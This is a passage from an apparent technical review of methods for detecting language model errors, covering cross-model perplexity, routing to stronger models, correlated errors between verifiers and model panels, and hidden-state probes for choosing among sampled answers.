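Letting the verifier answer the question and checking whether the two answers match did better than perplexity on all four tasks. Perplexity takes less compute, because a model can process a finished answer in one pass but must write its own token by token. On MMLU, where an answer is a single letter, this saves hardly any compute. On GSM8K, where solutions ran to as many as 256 tokens, it saves a lot, but perplexity's AUROC is also much lower.

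Perplexity may be weak on arithmetic because the verifier reads the first model's reasoning before the answer. Once a solution contains a wrong sum, the wrong total that follows from it is no longer surprising. Gorbett and Jana found that scoring only the final number worked slightly worse than scoring the whole solution, which is evidence against another possible explanation, that averaging over many harmless tokens dilutes the signal.

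Cross-model perplexity did worst on Mistral-7B's answers to TriviaQA questions that came with a passage. With Qwen2.5-7B as the verifier, its AUROC was 0.42, compared with 0.85 for Mistral's own entropy. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the two models failing on the same questions, since their accuracy differed by only one point. However, shared failures should pull AUROC towards 0.5, not below it. Mistral's perplexity on its own answers scored only 0.30, so its correct answers must have contained tokens that were improbable under both models. The wording of the answers is a likelier cause, and Gorbett and Jana also note that perplexity can penalise an unexpected phrasing of a correct answer.

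None of these averages isolates the errors that a model repeats in every sample. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) examines these errors more directly, using five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks with long answers. Its score measures how much less similar answers from different models are than answers from the same model, and needs only the generated text. Where each model's own samples varied little, the score was higher on wrong answers. This supports the idea that a second model can disagree with the first on its consistent errors, though the method requires generating answers from several models.

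### Passing suspect questions to the verifier

If the verifier is the more accurate model, a high perplexity can also decide which questions it should answer instead. Gorbett and Jana measured this kind of routing by the share of the accuracy gap that it recovers when a fraction c of questions goes to the stronger model:

recovered share at c = (accuracy with routing − weak model's accuracy) / (strong model's accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

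They then averaged this over all values of c. Suppose the weak model is right on 60% of questions and the strong one on 80%. Sending a random half to the strong model gives 70% on average, which recovers half of the gap. If perplexity picks the half and accuracy reaches 76%, routing recovers 80% of it. Random routing always recovers a share of about c, so its average is 0.5. (Gorbett and Jana describe random routing as scoring 0, but this doesn't follow from their formula.)

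On MMLU, routing by cross-model perplexity scored 0.80, compared with 0.55 for the answering model's own entropy, which is barely better than random. On GSM8K the scores were 0.63 and 0.58, and perplexity scored higher in 14 of 15 pairs. On TriviaQA with a passage, the two were nearly equal. A score can exceed 1 because a router that keeps the weak model's correct answers and replaces only its wrong ones can beat the strong model. The score exceeded 1 when Llama-3-8B verified Mistral-7B on GSM8K.

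Routing gains little if the model that receives the hard questions is no better at them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* simulated a router that passed questions to a more expensive GPT-4.1 model when a cheaper one's samples disagreed. The router's accuracy on GPQA peaked at 36%, compared with 40% for always using the mid-priced GPT-4.1 mini, because the most expensive model was more consistent but no more accurate.

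### The rate of false agreement

Errors that both models accept produce no disagreement. Gorbett and colleagues call it false agreement when two readers both accept the same false claim. Let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of false claims that each reader wrongly accepts, and let ρ be the correlation between their errors. The share that both accept is then

false agreement = p₁p₂ + ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

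This follows from the definition of correlation. For two events, the covariance is the probability that both happen minus the product of their separate probabilities. The correlation is the covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots. The term p₁p₂ is the overlap expected if the errors were independent, and the remaining term is the extra overlap due to correlation.

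Suppose one reader accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. The product is 0.5%, and the square roots are 0.30 and 0.218.

| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept | Share of the better reader's errors that the other rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (the maximum) | 5% | 0% |

False agreement can't exceed 5%, because the better reader accepts no more than that. The correlation therefore can't reach 1 when the error rates differ. A moderate correlation of 0.3 makes missed errors five times as common and removes almost half of the verifier's usefulness.

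### Accuracy, independence and model families

To measure these quantities, Gorbett and colleagues gave the same fixed claims to 15 open models from five families, with between 1.7 and 405 billion parameters. The claims came from five datasets:

- Geometry of Truth, which contains short statements such as "The city of Krasnodar is in Russia"
- TruthfulQA
- BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage
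- RTE, which asks whether one text follows from another
- IMDB, a set of film reviews with claims about whether each is positive

The model pairs and datasets gave 498 combinations. The researchers read each model's judgment of a claim both from the probability of "Yes" after the question "Is this claim true?", without any reasoning, and from a linear probe on the final layer. Their simplest probe, mass-mean, measures how far a hidden state lies along the line from the average false claim to the average true one. They also trained logistic probes like those described earlier.

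At the models' own thresholds, pairs of outputs both accepted 30.2% of false claims, largely because the models said "Yes" too often. Gorbett and colleagues therefore moved each output's threshold until it accepted as many claims as the probe it was compared with. False agreement was then 13.3% for outputs and 9.1% for mass-mean probes. The formula splits these averages into two parts:

| Reader | Overlap expected from independent errors | Extra overlap from correlation | False agreement |
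|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 9.3% | 4.0% | 13.3% |
| Mass-mean probes | 5.4% | 3.7% | 9.1% |

Nearly all of the improvement came from lower error rates. The probes' errors were no more independent than the outputs' errors, with average correlations of 0.28 and 0.25 respectively. Logistic probes gave a similar result. Unlike the outputs, the probes had the advantage of learning from labelled claims, which makes their lack of greater independence more striking. On average, the less accurate probe in a pair rejected only about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate one had accepted.

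Choosing models from different families also helped little. With mass-mean probes, the correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With logistic probes, false agreement rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. Two families each contained only one model, which was relatively inaccurate and could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without those two models, the logistic figures were equal at 8.4%, and the mass-mean difference was still about one point. False agreement in individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so family is a poor guide to whether a particular pair will work.

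The formula shows why accuracy can matter more than low correlation. If two readers each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.35, the false agreement rate is 9.6%. Lowering the correlation to 0.25 reduces it to 8.0%. Keeping the correlation at 0.35 but replacing one reader with another that accepts only 10% of false claims reduces it to 6.2%. The least correlated pair can even be a poor choice. On BoolQ, its false agreement rate was 12.8%, compared with 6.3% for the best pair, because its models were also less accurate.

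Gorbett and Jana had viewed diversity more favourably. They concluded that diversity, rather than greater ability, made cross-model perplexity work on MMLU, because its AUROC was unrelated to how much more accurate the verifier was, and the highest value, 0.896, came from two models of similar size and different families. But in two closer comparisons from their results, the verifier from the same family as the answering model did better. For answers from Llama-1B, Llama-3-8B scored 0.82 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.79, although the Qwen model was 10 points more accurate on these questions. For answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.84 and Llama-3-8B 0.75. On TriviaQA with a passage, by contrast with MMLU, a more accurate verifier tended to give a higher AUROC. Two answering models are too few to settle the matter, but these results give no reason to prefer a different family in general.

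### The consistency floor

Computing false agreement requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett and colleagues' consistency floor gives a guaranteed minimum without that knowledge. It uses complement pairs, in which exactly one claim is true:

consistency floor = share of pairs in which both readers accept both claims

If a pair contains one true claim and one false claim, a reader that accepts both has accepted the false one. When two readers each accept both claims, they share an error, whichever claim is false. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore a floor on false agreement, the rate at which both readers accept the false claim. Suppose two readers judge 100 pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. If both also accept the true claim in 6 of those 10, false agreement is 10% and the floor is 6%.

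In each of the other 4 pairs, at least one reader accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, a consistent error called a flip. If both readers flip, neither contradicts itself or the other, so their verdicts look the same as if both were right. If only one flips, the other visibly contradicts itself by accepting both claims, but without labels nobody can tell whether the claim both readers accept is the false one. Checking more pairs doesn't help, as with a single reader.

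The floor finds much more with some readers than with others. The table compares mass-mean probes with outputs. The probes were trained on both claims of each pair, and the outputs were adjusted to accept as many claims as the probes do.

| Dataset | Outputs: shared errors in the floor | Outputs: shared flips | Probes: shared errors in the floor | Probes: shared flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry of Truth | 78% | 1% | 77% | 1% |
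| BoolQ | 33% | 29% | 5% | 73% |
| RTE | 30% | 27% | 21% | 47% |
| IMDB | 45% | 17% | 34% | 26% |

In the remaining shared errors, only one reader flipped. On BoolQ, the floor counted only 5% of the errors that two probes shared. It counted 20% when Gorbett and colleagues trained the probes on just one claim from each pair, which put less pressure on the probes to be consistent. A low floor is therefore not evidence that two readers rarely share errors.

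The upper bound on false agreement is less useful than the floor. Without labels, it is the share of pairs in which both readers accept the same claim, and for outputs the median share was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset. The floor also requires well-formed pairs. The researchers built theirs from the structure of the datasets, but a user would have to generate complements for new claims and could get some wrong.

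### Finding the errors that two readers share

The floor estimates how many errors two readers share but doesn't identify which of the other claims they both accept are false. Gorbett and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both models' hidden states to rank the claims both probes had accepted. When training and test claims came from the same dataset, the classifier's AUROC averaged 0.82 on errors shared by mass-mean probes.

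A classifier using only the better of the two models did slightly better than one using both, so the signal didn't lie in any relation between the models. Ordinary logistic probes, trained to separate true claims from false ones, reached 0.90 on the same task. The errors that two weak probes share are therefore easier to find with a stronger probe than with a detector built for shared errors.

A simpler score needs no labels beyond those used to train the probes. When both probes agree on a claim, the score is the distance between the threshold of 0.5 and whichever probe's output is closer to it. A small distance marks the claim as suspect. For outputs of 0.95 and 0.55, the distance is 0.05. This score reached an AUROC of 0.77 with logistic probes, above the trained detector's 0.73, and 0.71 with mass-mean probes, below the detector's 0.82.

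The trained detectors did much worse on datasets they had not seen, with averages of 0.64 to 0.66. Detectors for mass-mean probes still scored 0.82 on IMDB but only 0.54 on TruthfulQA, where the false claims are common misconceptions. In 67 of 428 combinations, the detector did worse than chance. Its lowest AUROC was 0.11, which means it ranked most of the true claims as more suspect than the false ones. A shared-error detector therefore needs labelled examples of the kind of question people will use it on, and one could also use those labels to train a better truth probe.

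### Why the estimates of overlap differ

Tan and colleagues describe self-consistent errors as specific to each model. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This seems to conflict with Gorbett and colleagues' finding that a second probe misses about 60% of the better probe's errors.

The two figures measure different things. Tan and colleagues counted an overlap only if Llama gave the same wrong answer as Qwen and repeated it every time. An open question has many possible wrong answers, so two models can both be wrong but give different ones. Gorbett and colleagues' readers could only accept or reject a claim, so two readers that wrongly accept a false claim necessarily agree. A low overlap also doesn't establish that the models' errors are independent. If Llama made self-consistent errors on 5% of all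 questions, and these were unrelated to Qwen's errors, the overlap would be about 5% of Qwen's errors. The 9.6% overlap would be nearly twice that.

A verifier can also accept an answer that it wouldn't have produced. A model that would never have named Caerleon might still rate it as a plausible Welsh heritage site. Tan and colleagues' detection results suggest that this happens. If the verifier had ranked every error that Llama wouldn't repeat above all correct answers, and had done no better than chance on the other 9.6% of errors, the AUROC for Qwen2.5-14B would have been about 0.95. The cross-model probe came close on TriviaQA, at 0.93, but reached only 0.81 on SciQ. The overlap in generated answers therefore gives too optimistic an estimate of how many errors a verifier will catch.

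Fixed claims are also an imperfect guide to this use. A dataset may contain false claims that no model would make, whereas a generated error is at least plausible to the model that wrote it. Gorbett and colleagues suggest that errors may correlate more on generated answers but did not test this. A direct test would measure how often a verifier accepts another model's self-consistent errors at a threshold where it accepts most of that model's correct answers.

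### Agreement among several models

Adding more models doesn't remove the problem of shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 GPQA questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, or 71%, compared with the 38% expected from how often each model chose each letter. The excess was similar for Claude Haiku 4.5 but not statistically significant for Claude Opus 4.7. The samples are small, and a few questions may have a wrong answer key, which would make correct models appear to share an error. In a larger test on legal questions, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model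 was right on 90.5%.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, expressed such correlations as a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) · average correlation)

Kohli had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from, contradicted or was neutral towards another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 · 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent votes. With that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, so unanimity was still a useful filter, as it was for repeated runs of one model. Some of the shared errors may be defensible readings, because people often disagree about these sentence pairs and Kohli counted any departure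 from the majority of 100 annotators as an error.

High correlations can also arise without shared mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some of this correlation comes from the unpredictability of events, because if three well-calibrated forecasters all give an event a 20% chance and it happens, all three have a large error in the same direction.

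Correlations between pairs of models also can't show how often all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) calls that rate β. Any rule that picks one of the models' answers, including a vote or a router, can be right on at most 1 − β of the questions. Suppose three models answer four questions. Model A gets questions 1 and 2 wrong, and model B gets 1 and 3 wrong. If model C gets 1 and 4 wrong, all three fail on question 1, so β is 25%. If C instead gets 2 and 3 wrong, at least one model is right on every question, so β is 0. The pairwise correlations are the same in both cases, because each model makes two errors and each pair shares one.

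Chen measured β for 67 models from 21 providers. On MATH-500, all of them failed on 17 of 330 problems, which limits any rule for selecting among their answers to 94.8% accuracy. The best single model got 83.6%. On 79 GPQA questions, at least one model was right on every question when given four options, but all of them failed on 10 when they had to write their own answers. The multiple-choice result is partly luck, since among dozens of models that can't solve a question, some will usually pick the right letter, and their correct answers are of little use if no signal can identify them.

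Simple voting fell well short of these limits. Chen tested every group of three from a pool of 15 models, and on a hard multiple-choice set the majority vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the group's best member. Weaker models often outvoted a stronger one. But when Chen used models of similar accuracy, a group of three different models beat three samples from the best model by an average of 2.7 points, because the group gained diversity without losing accuracy.

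## Using internal signals to choose among sampled answers

A model that usually gets a question wrong may answer it correctly in some samples. A majority vote then returns the wrong answer, but a score computed from the model's hidden states might be higher for the right one. In a weighted vote, each sample adds its score to the total for its answer. Best-of-n returns the sample with the highest score, regardless of how often its answer occurs.

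### How far weights can change a vote

In a weighted vote, sample i counts as wᵢ votes instead of one:

chosen answer = the a that maximises Σ wᵢ · 1(aᵢ = a)

Suppose six of ten samples give the same wrong answer and four give the right one. The right answer wins a weighted vote only if its average weight is more than 6/4 = 1.5 times that of the wrong answer. If the right answer's average weight is 0.8, its total is 3.2. That is enough to win if the wrong answer's average weight is 0.5, for a total of 3.0, but not if it is 0.6, for a total of 3.6. If the six wrong samples had all given different answers, the right answer would have won an unweighted vote.

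The required ratio rises quickly as right answers become rarer. In the Welsh town example, where one sample in thirty was correct, "Blaenavon" would need more than 29 times the average weight of "Caerleon". If all ten samples give the same wrong answer, the right answer's total weight is 0, so selection alone cannot correct a self-consistent error. It can help only when the samples disagree, and in those cases a consistency check already indicates a possible error.

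The scale of the weights matters as well as their order. Squaring the weights 0.8 and 0.6 gives 0.64 and 0.36. If every sample with the same answer has the same weight, the totals become 2.56 and 2.16, and the right answer now wins. Raising the weights to a higher power lets one high score outweigh more low ones. A power of 0 gives a plain majority vote, and a very high power gives nearly the same result as best-of-n.

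### Weighting votes by internal consistency

Xie and colleagues used internal consistency, the share of intermediate layers that agree with the final answer, as the weight:

1. Sample 40 solutions to a true-or-false question.
2. At the token that states each answer, decode every layer and correct its bias.
3. Compute the internal consistency of each answer.
4. Add up the scores for "True" and for "False", and return the answer with the larger total.

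The table gives the average accuracy over their four datasets when the models reasoned step by step. In the last column, the layers have different weights, which the researchers learned from 500 separate questions per dataset.

| Model | One greedy answer | Majority vote | Weighted vote | Weighted vote, tuned layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 60.6% | 61.8% | 62.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama-2-13B | 67.9% | 68.9% | 70.6% | 71.2% |
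| Mistral-7B | 71.2% | 74.6% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.8% | 79.6% | 80.6% | 81.1% |

Xie and colleagues report improvements of 1.8 to 4.9 points, but these figures match the gains over a single greedy answer, and most of that improvement comes from voting. Compared with a majority vote over the same 40 samples, the untuned weights added 0.6 to 1.7 points. With a second kind of prompt, which splits each problem into simpler ones, they added 0.1 to 1.2 points.

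The gains may be small partly because the weights differ too little. In the puzzle about Polly the jompus, the highest score among the sampled solutions was only 1.33 times the lowest. Even if every right answer had the highest score and every wrong one the lowest, the weights could overturn a wrong majority of 22 to 18 but not one of 23 to 17.

Tuning the layer weights raised the gain over a majority vote to between 1.3 and 3.6 points across both kinds of prompt. Weights learned on one set of logic puzzles worked almost as well on the other three datasets, so they probably reflect which layers are informative in general. But tuning requires labelled questions, which the competing weights based on the final layer's confidence did not use, so part of the tuned version's lead over them may come from the labels.

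Scoring the samples takes little computation because the program decodes the layers at only one token per solution. Most of the computation goes into generating the 40 solutions, which a majority vote also requires.

### LiLaVe and four ways to use its score

*Lightweight Latent Verifiers for Efficient Meta-Generation Strategies* (Piotrowski, Drzewakowski and colleagues, 2025) describes LiLaVe, a classifier trained to score solutions to mathematics problems. It uses the hidden states of the last 16 tokens of a solution at five layers of Llama 3.1 8B: the last layer and the 2nd, 4th, 8th and 16th from the end. For each of these 80 hidden states, a set of 30 small decision trees uses the hidden state and its position to estimate the probability that the final answer is correct. The LiLaVe score is the average of the 80 estimates.

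For each dataset, the researchers trained LiLaVe on 1,000 problems, each solved at five temperatures from 0 to 1. Its AUROC on five test sets was between 0.78 and 0.93. Scores based on the probabilities of the last tokens reached 0.63 to 0.81, even though the researchers chose the number of tokens that worked best on each test set. They also compared LiLaVe with two full-sized language models that others had fine-tuned as verifiers on more than 250,000 examples each. The better one scored between 0.75 and 0.90, about the same as LiLaVe.

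Piotrowski and colleagues used the score in four rules. They tested the first, second and fourth on linear equations, competition problems from MATH, and two versions of GSM-Symbolic, a set of school arithmetic problems generated from templates. They show results for the third on linear equations and the easier GSM-Symbolic version.

| Rule | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | Sample up to 16 solutions and return the one with the highest score | Less accurate than weighted voting, and with many samples also less accurate than a majority vote |
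| Weighted voting | Sample up to 16 solutions and add up the scores for each answer | More accurate than both alternatives on all four sets, with the largest lead on MATH and only a slight one on GSM-Symbolic |
| Conditional voting | Write one solution; if its score is below a threshold, sample n more and take a majority vote | More accurate than an ordinary majority vote for the same number of samples, except at large budgets |
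| Conditional self-correction | Write one solution; if its score is below a threshold, ask the model to correct it | Clear gains on linear equations and the harder GSM-Symbolic version, small gains on the other two |

Conditional voting saves computation on questions that look easy. If a share f of first solutions score below the threshold, the method uses an average of 1 + f · n samples per question. With f = 0.3 and n = 16, this is 5.8 samples, compared with 16 for voting on every question. However, the first solution was always decoded greedily, and single greedy answers tend to be more accurate on such problems than answers sampled at a temperature of 1. Some of the advantage at small sample counts may therefore come from the first solution instead of the score. Choosing the same share of questions at random for a vote would separate the two effects.

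When the researchers asked the model to correct every solution, accuracy fell by 15 to 30 points. This was partly because they told the model that its solution contained mistakes and its answer was incorrect, even when the answer was right. Suppose a model gets 600 of 1,000 problems right, and the request repairs 20% of wrong answers but spoils half of the right ones. Sending the request for every answer repairs 80 and spoils 300, a loss of 22 points. If the score flags 70% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones, sending the request only for flagged answers repairs 56 and spoils 30, a gain of 2.6 points.

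Of the four rules, only self-correction can replace an error the model would repeat in every sample, because the program tells the model to abandon its old solution and write a new one. Conditional voting fails on such an error because the program accepts the wrong answer when its score is high and draws extra samples that repeat it when the score is low.

The best threshold for self-correction ranged from 0.41 to 0.81 across the four sets. Piotrowski and colleagues chose it using the same results that showed the gains, so a user who has to set the threshold in advance should expect somewhat smaller gains. The classifier also transfers unevenly. It had an AUROC of 0.84 on MATH and 0.87 on linear equations when trained on GSM8K, but only 0.53 on linear equations when trained on MATH.

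LiLaVe scored 1,319 solutions in 3.4 seconds on a laptop's processor, while a full-sized verifier took nearly 20 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor. These times exclude the time spent writing the solutions and extracting the hidden states, and the researchers warn that extraction can slow generation considerably. If the full-sized verifier is about as large as the model that writes the solutions, replacing it with LiLaVe at most halves the total time.

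### Think@n

Conditional voting reduces the number of questions that need many samples. Think@n, a rule by Chen and colleagues, shortens half of the samples on every question. It uses their deep-thinking ratio, the share of tokens whose predictions settle only in late layers:

1. Start 48 solutions to a problem and stop each one after 50 tokens.
2. Compute the deep-thinking ratio of each beginning.
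3. Discard the 24 solutions with the lowest ratios.
4. Finish the other 24 and take a majority vote.

The table compares Think@n with a majority vote over all 48 solutions and with a rule that keeps the 24 beginnings on which the final layer's distributions are most concentrated. The final-layer rule takes about as much compute as Think@n.

| Model and problems | Vote of 48 | Think@n | Kept by final-layer certainty |
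|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 92.7% | 94.7% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2024 | 92.7% | 93.3% | 91.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 80.0% | 80.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPQA-Diamond | 73.8% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2025 | 86.7% | 90.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, AIME 2024 | 93.3% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, HMMT 2025 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 63.3% |
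| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, GPQA-Diamond | 67.8% | 69.7% | 68.2% |

Think@n was at least as accurate as the full vote in all eight comparisons and used 48% to 50% fewer tokens. On AIME 2025, it reduced GPT-OSS-120B's output from 307,600 tokens per problem to 155,400.

Any rule that stops half of the solutions after 50 tokens uses about half as much computation. It is less clear why accuracy didn't fall. Voting usually gains little accuracy beyond the first dozen or so samples, so a random half of the solutions might do nearly as well as all 48. The most informative comparison would be a vote over 24 solutions chosen at random, which Chen and colleagues did not report.

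The gains over the full vote are also small. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, so a gain of 2 points is less than one problem. In a separate comparison on the same set, the researchers report the accuracy of the 48-solution vote as 90.0% instead of 92.7%, a difference larger than the gain. Think@n beats the final-layer rule in seven of eight comparisons, which is better evidence that the ratio carries some information because both rules keep the same number of solutions.

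The first 50 tokens probably contain little of that information. The average GPT-OSS-120B solution to these problems had about 6,400 tokens, so the rule ranks solutions before the model has done almost any of the mathematics. It cannot detect later calculation errors. At most, it can detect that some ways of starting a problem work out better than others. Using the first 100 to 2,000 tokens gave slightly lower accuracy, between 92.0% and 92.7%, and using the complete solutions gave 94.0%. Differences this small on 30 problems don't show which length is best.

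### Comparing layers while the answer is being written

Some rules intervene earlier still and compare layers at each step of generation. As Chen and colleagues recount, DoLa (2023), a method by Chuang and colleagues, grew out of the finding that factual knowledge is often more salient in particular layers. It contrasts the logits of a higher layer with those of a lower one. In its simplest form, such a rule scores each token v by

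contrast(v) = log p_L(v) − log p_ℓ(v)

Suppose the last layer gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4, and an earlier layer gives them 0.4 and 0.1. Greedy decoding picks the first token, but contrasting the layers picks the second, because its probability quadrupled while the first token's rose by a quarter. The rule has to consider only tokens that are fairly probable in the last layer. Otherwise it would pick a nonsensical token whose probability rose from one in a billion to one in a million.

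DoLa favours tokens whose probability rises late in the network. Weighting by internal consistency does roughly the opposite by favouring answers on which earlier layers already agree. CoCoA, the decoder by Subbalakshmi and colleagues that penalises unstable hidden states, is closer to the second approach. Most of its gain did not depend on that penalty, so a decoder's success doesn't show that its assumption about the layers is right.

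These decoders can produce answers that ordinary sampling would almost never give, so the limit on voting does not apply to them. They could in principle correct a self-consistent error, but they could also turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A test would have to count both kinds of change on questions where all ordinary samples agree.

### A calibrated probe that selects poorly

Xi and colleagues report the clearest negative result on selection. They trained a linear probe on Qwen3-14B's solutions to 10,000 trivia questions, applying it at the token just before the final answer, after the model had finished reasoning. They compared the probe with the confidence score from 1 to 100 that the model output beside each answer, then used the probe to pick one of 32 samples. A perfect selector would solve every question with at least one correct sample.

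| Questions | Calibration error, stated confidence | Calibration error, probe | Majority vote of 32 | Highest probe score of 32 | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.178 | 0.015 | 77.1% | 77.8% | 87.9% |
| EntityQuestions | 0.529 | 0.014 | 30.6% | 31.5% | 44.7% |
| NQ-Open | 0.436 | 0.078 | 49.2% | 45.8% | 69.5% |
| SimpleQA | 0.661 | 0.075 | 7.7% | 7.4% | 24.6% |

On every dataset, including the three it had not been trained on, the probe had at most a fifth of the calibration error of the model's stated confidence. But picking the answer with the highest probe score was only about as accurate as a majority vote, except on NQ-Open, where it was 3.4 points less accurate. With Ministral-3-8B, a model from another family, the probe was slightly less accurate than the vote on three datasets and equally accurate on the fourth. Using a different layer would have made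 little difference, since Qwen's selection accuracy on TriviaQA stayed between 74.8% and 77.8% across all 40 layers.

A well-calibrated probe can still give all answers to a question the same score, which makes it useless for choosing among them. To measure how well their probe separated right from wrong answers to the same question, Xi and colleagues computed its within-question AUROC on questions where the ten sampled answers included both. They also computed it for each answer's frequency, the signal that a majority vote uses.

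| Questions | Probe, all answers | Probe, within questions | Answer frequency, within questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.95 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| EntityQuestions | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| NQ-Open | 0.83 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| SimpleQA | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.51 |

Across all four sets, the within-question AUROC was 0.65 for the probe and 0.64 for answer frequency. The probe is much better at separating questions the model can answer from those it can't than at separating right from wrong answers to the same question. It trailed the vote by the most on NQ-Open, where it also ranked answers slightly worse than frequency did.

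A probe with an AUROC of 0.65 will seldom find a rare right answer among many wrong ones. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, a single right answer among 32 samples would get the highest score about 9% of the time, while a random choice would pick it 3% of the time.

For many questions, choosing among sampled answers also cannot improve accuracy, because the answers are all right or all wrong. On TriviaQA, only 266 of the 1,000 questions had both right and wrong answers among ten samples. Even with 32 samples, every answer was wrong for 12% of the TriviaQA questions and 75% of the SimpleQA questions.

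Xi and colleagues therefore used the probe to improve the model's stated confidence. They replaced the confidence stated in the model's own solutions with the probe's score, then fine-tuned the base version of the model on the result. Average calibration error on the three datasets not used in training fell from 0.542 to 0.113. It fell further, to 0.099, when they labeled every solution to a question with the average of the probe's scores for that question. This label doesn't distinguish between answers to the same question, so its success is consistent with the view that the probe's reliable information is about the question.

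### Do the gains on mathematics conflict with this result?

LiLaVe improved weighted voting on all four sets of mathematics problems. This is consistent with what Xi and colleagues found, because they tested their probe only by picking the answer with the highest score (best-of-n). LiLaVe also did poorly under that rule, which was less accurate than a majority vote when there were many samples.

They tested weighting each vote by the confidence their fine-tuned model stated. With 16 samples per trivia question, accuracy was 79.1% for the weighted vote, 78.6% for the majority vote and 77.8% for the most confident answer. LiLaVe's rules ranked in the same order on mathematics. The weighted vote's 0.5-point lead over the majority vote is within the margin of error, but its 1.3-point lead over the most confident answer is not.

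The remaining difference is that LiLaVe's weights clearly helped on MATH. One likely reason is that Piotrowski and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1, while Xi and colleagues sampled at 0.6. Higher temperatures produce more careless errors, which seem easier to detect. LiLaVe-style classifiers trained on GSM8K solutions sampled at 0.6 had an average AUROC of 0.79 on greedy solutions and 0.89 on solutions sampled at 1.1. Some of the benefit of weighting may therefore come from removing errors that a lower temperature would have avoided.

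The training data may matter as well. LiLaVe was trained on the kind of problem it was tested on, whereas the probe by Xi and colleagues was trained only on trivia. But that probe's selections barely beat the vote even on trivia, so the change of dataset can't be the whole explanation. Hidden states may also contain more information about the particular answer when it is the result of a calculation than when it is a recalled fact. A within-question AUROC for LiLaVe would test this, but Piotrowski and colleagues report only AUROC over all answers.

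### Why the top score gets less reliable with more samples

Drawing more samples makes it more likely that at least one answer is right, but also that at least one wrong answer gets a very high score. Best-of-n returns the answer with the highest score, so a few wrong answers that the scorer rates too highly can determine the result.

Suppose 60% of a model's samples for a question give the right answer and 40% share one wrong answer. A scorer ranks 5% of the wrong samples (2% of all samples) above every right one, and the other wrong samples below every right one. Its within-question AUROC is 0.95, which is excellent, but best-of-n selection picks the wrong answer whenever the n samples include one of the high-scoring wrong ones.

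| Samples | Chance of at least one misleading answer | Highest possible accuracy of best-of-n | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 90% | 68% |
| 15 | 26% | 74% | 79% |
| 99 | 86% | 14% | 98% |

With five samples, choosing the highest-scoring answer works much better than voting, but with 99 it works much worse, even though the scorer is the same. A misleading answer has less influence in a weighted vote because it adds only its own weight to a total built from many samples.

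Best-of-n accuracy would instead keep improving with more samples if right answers were more common than wrong ones among the very highest scores. AUROC isn't enough to predict whether accuracy will rise or fall, because it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while best-of-n depends on the few answers with the highest scores. With the probe by Xi and colleagues, selection accuracy on TriviaQA stayed at 77.8% when the number of samples rose from 16 to 32, while the accuracy of the best possible choice rose from 86.0% to 87.9%.

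Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, observed a decline with a different score based on hidden states. They sampled up to 99 answers per question from Llama 3.1 8B and picked the one with the highest stable rank, a measure that Tang and Yang had proposed in 2025. It treats the hidden states of a response as a table H with one row per token:

stable rank = (sum of the squares of all entries of H) / (largest singular value of H)²

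The denominator measures how much of the total lies along the strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the hidden states point the same way and 5 if they spread equally over five perpendicular directions. On two sets of factual questions and on MATH-500, choosing by stable rank was clearly less accurate than a majority vote, and its accuracy sometimes fell with more samples.

Marina and colleagues explain that an elaborate wrong answer can spread over many directions and a short correct one over few. Stable rank was therefore only weakly related to correctness, and more samples brought more outliers with a wide spread. In the same experiments, weighting votes by the model's own assessment of each answer worked better. The researchers attribute this to the vote, in which scattered errors still cancel out. However, the two rules also use different scores, so the comparison doesn't isolate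 the effect of voting.

Their own method trains a ranker for the choice that selection requires. They discarded training questions on which all the sampled answers were right or all were wrong, so the ranker could learn only from differences between answers to the same question. It uses five features:

- the length of the answer
- its frequency compared with that of the most common answer
- how close its meaning is to the average of all the answers
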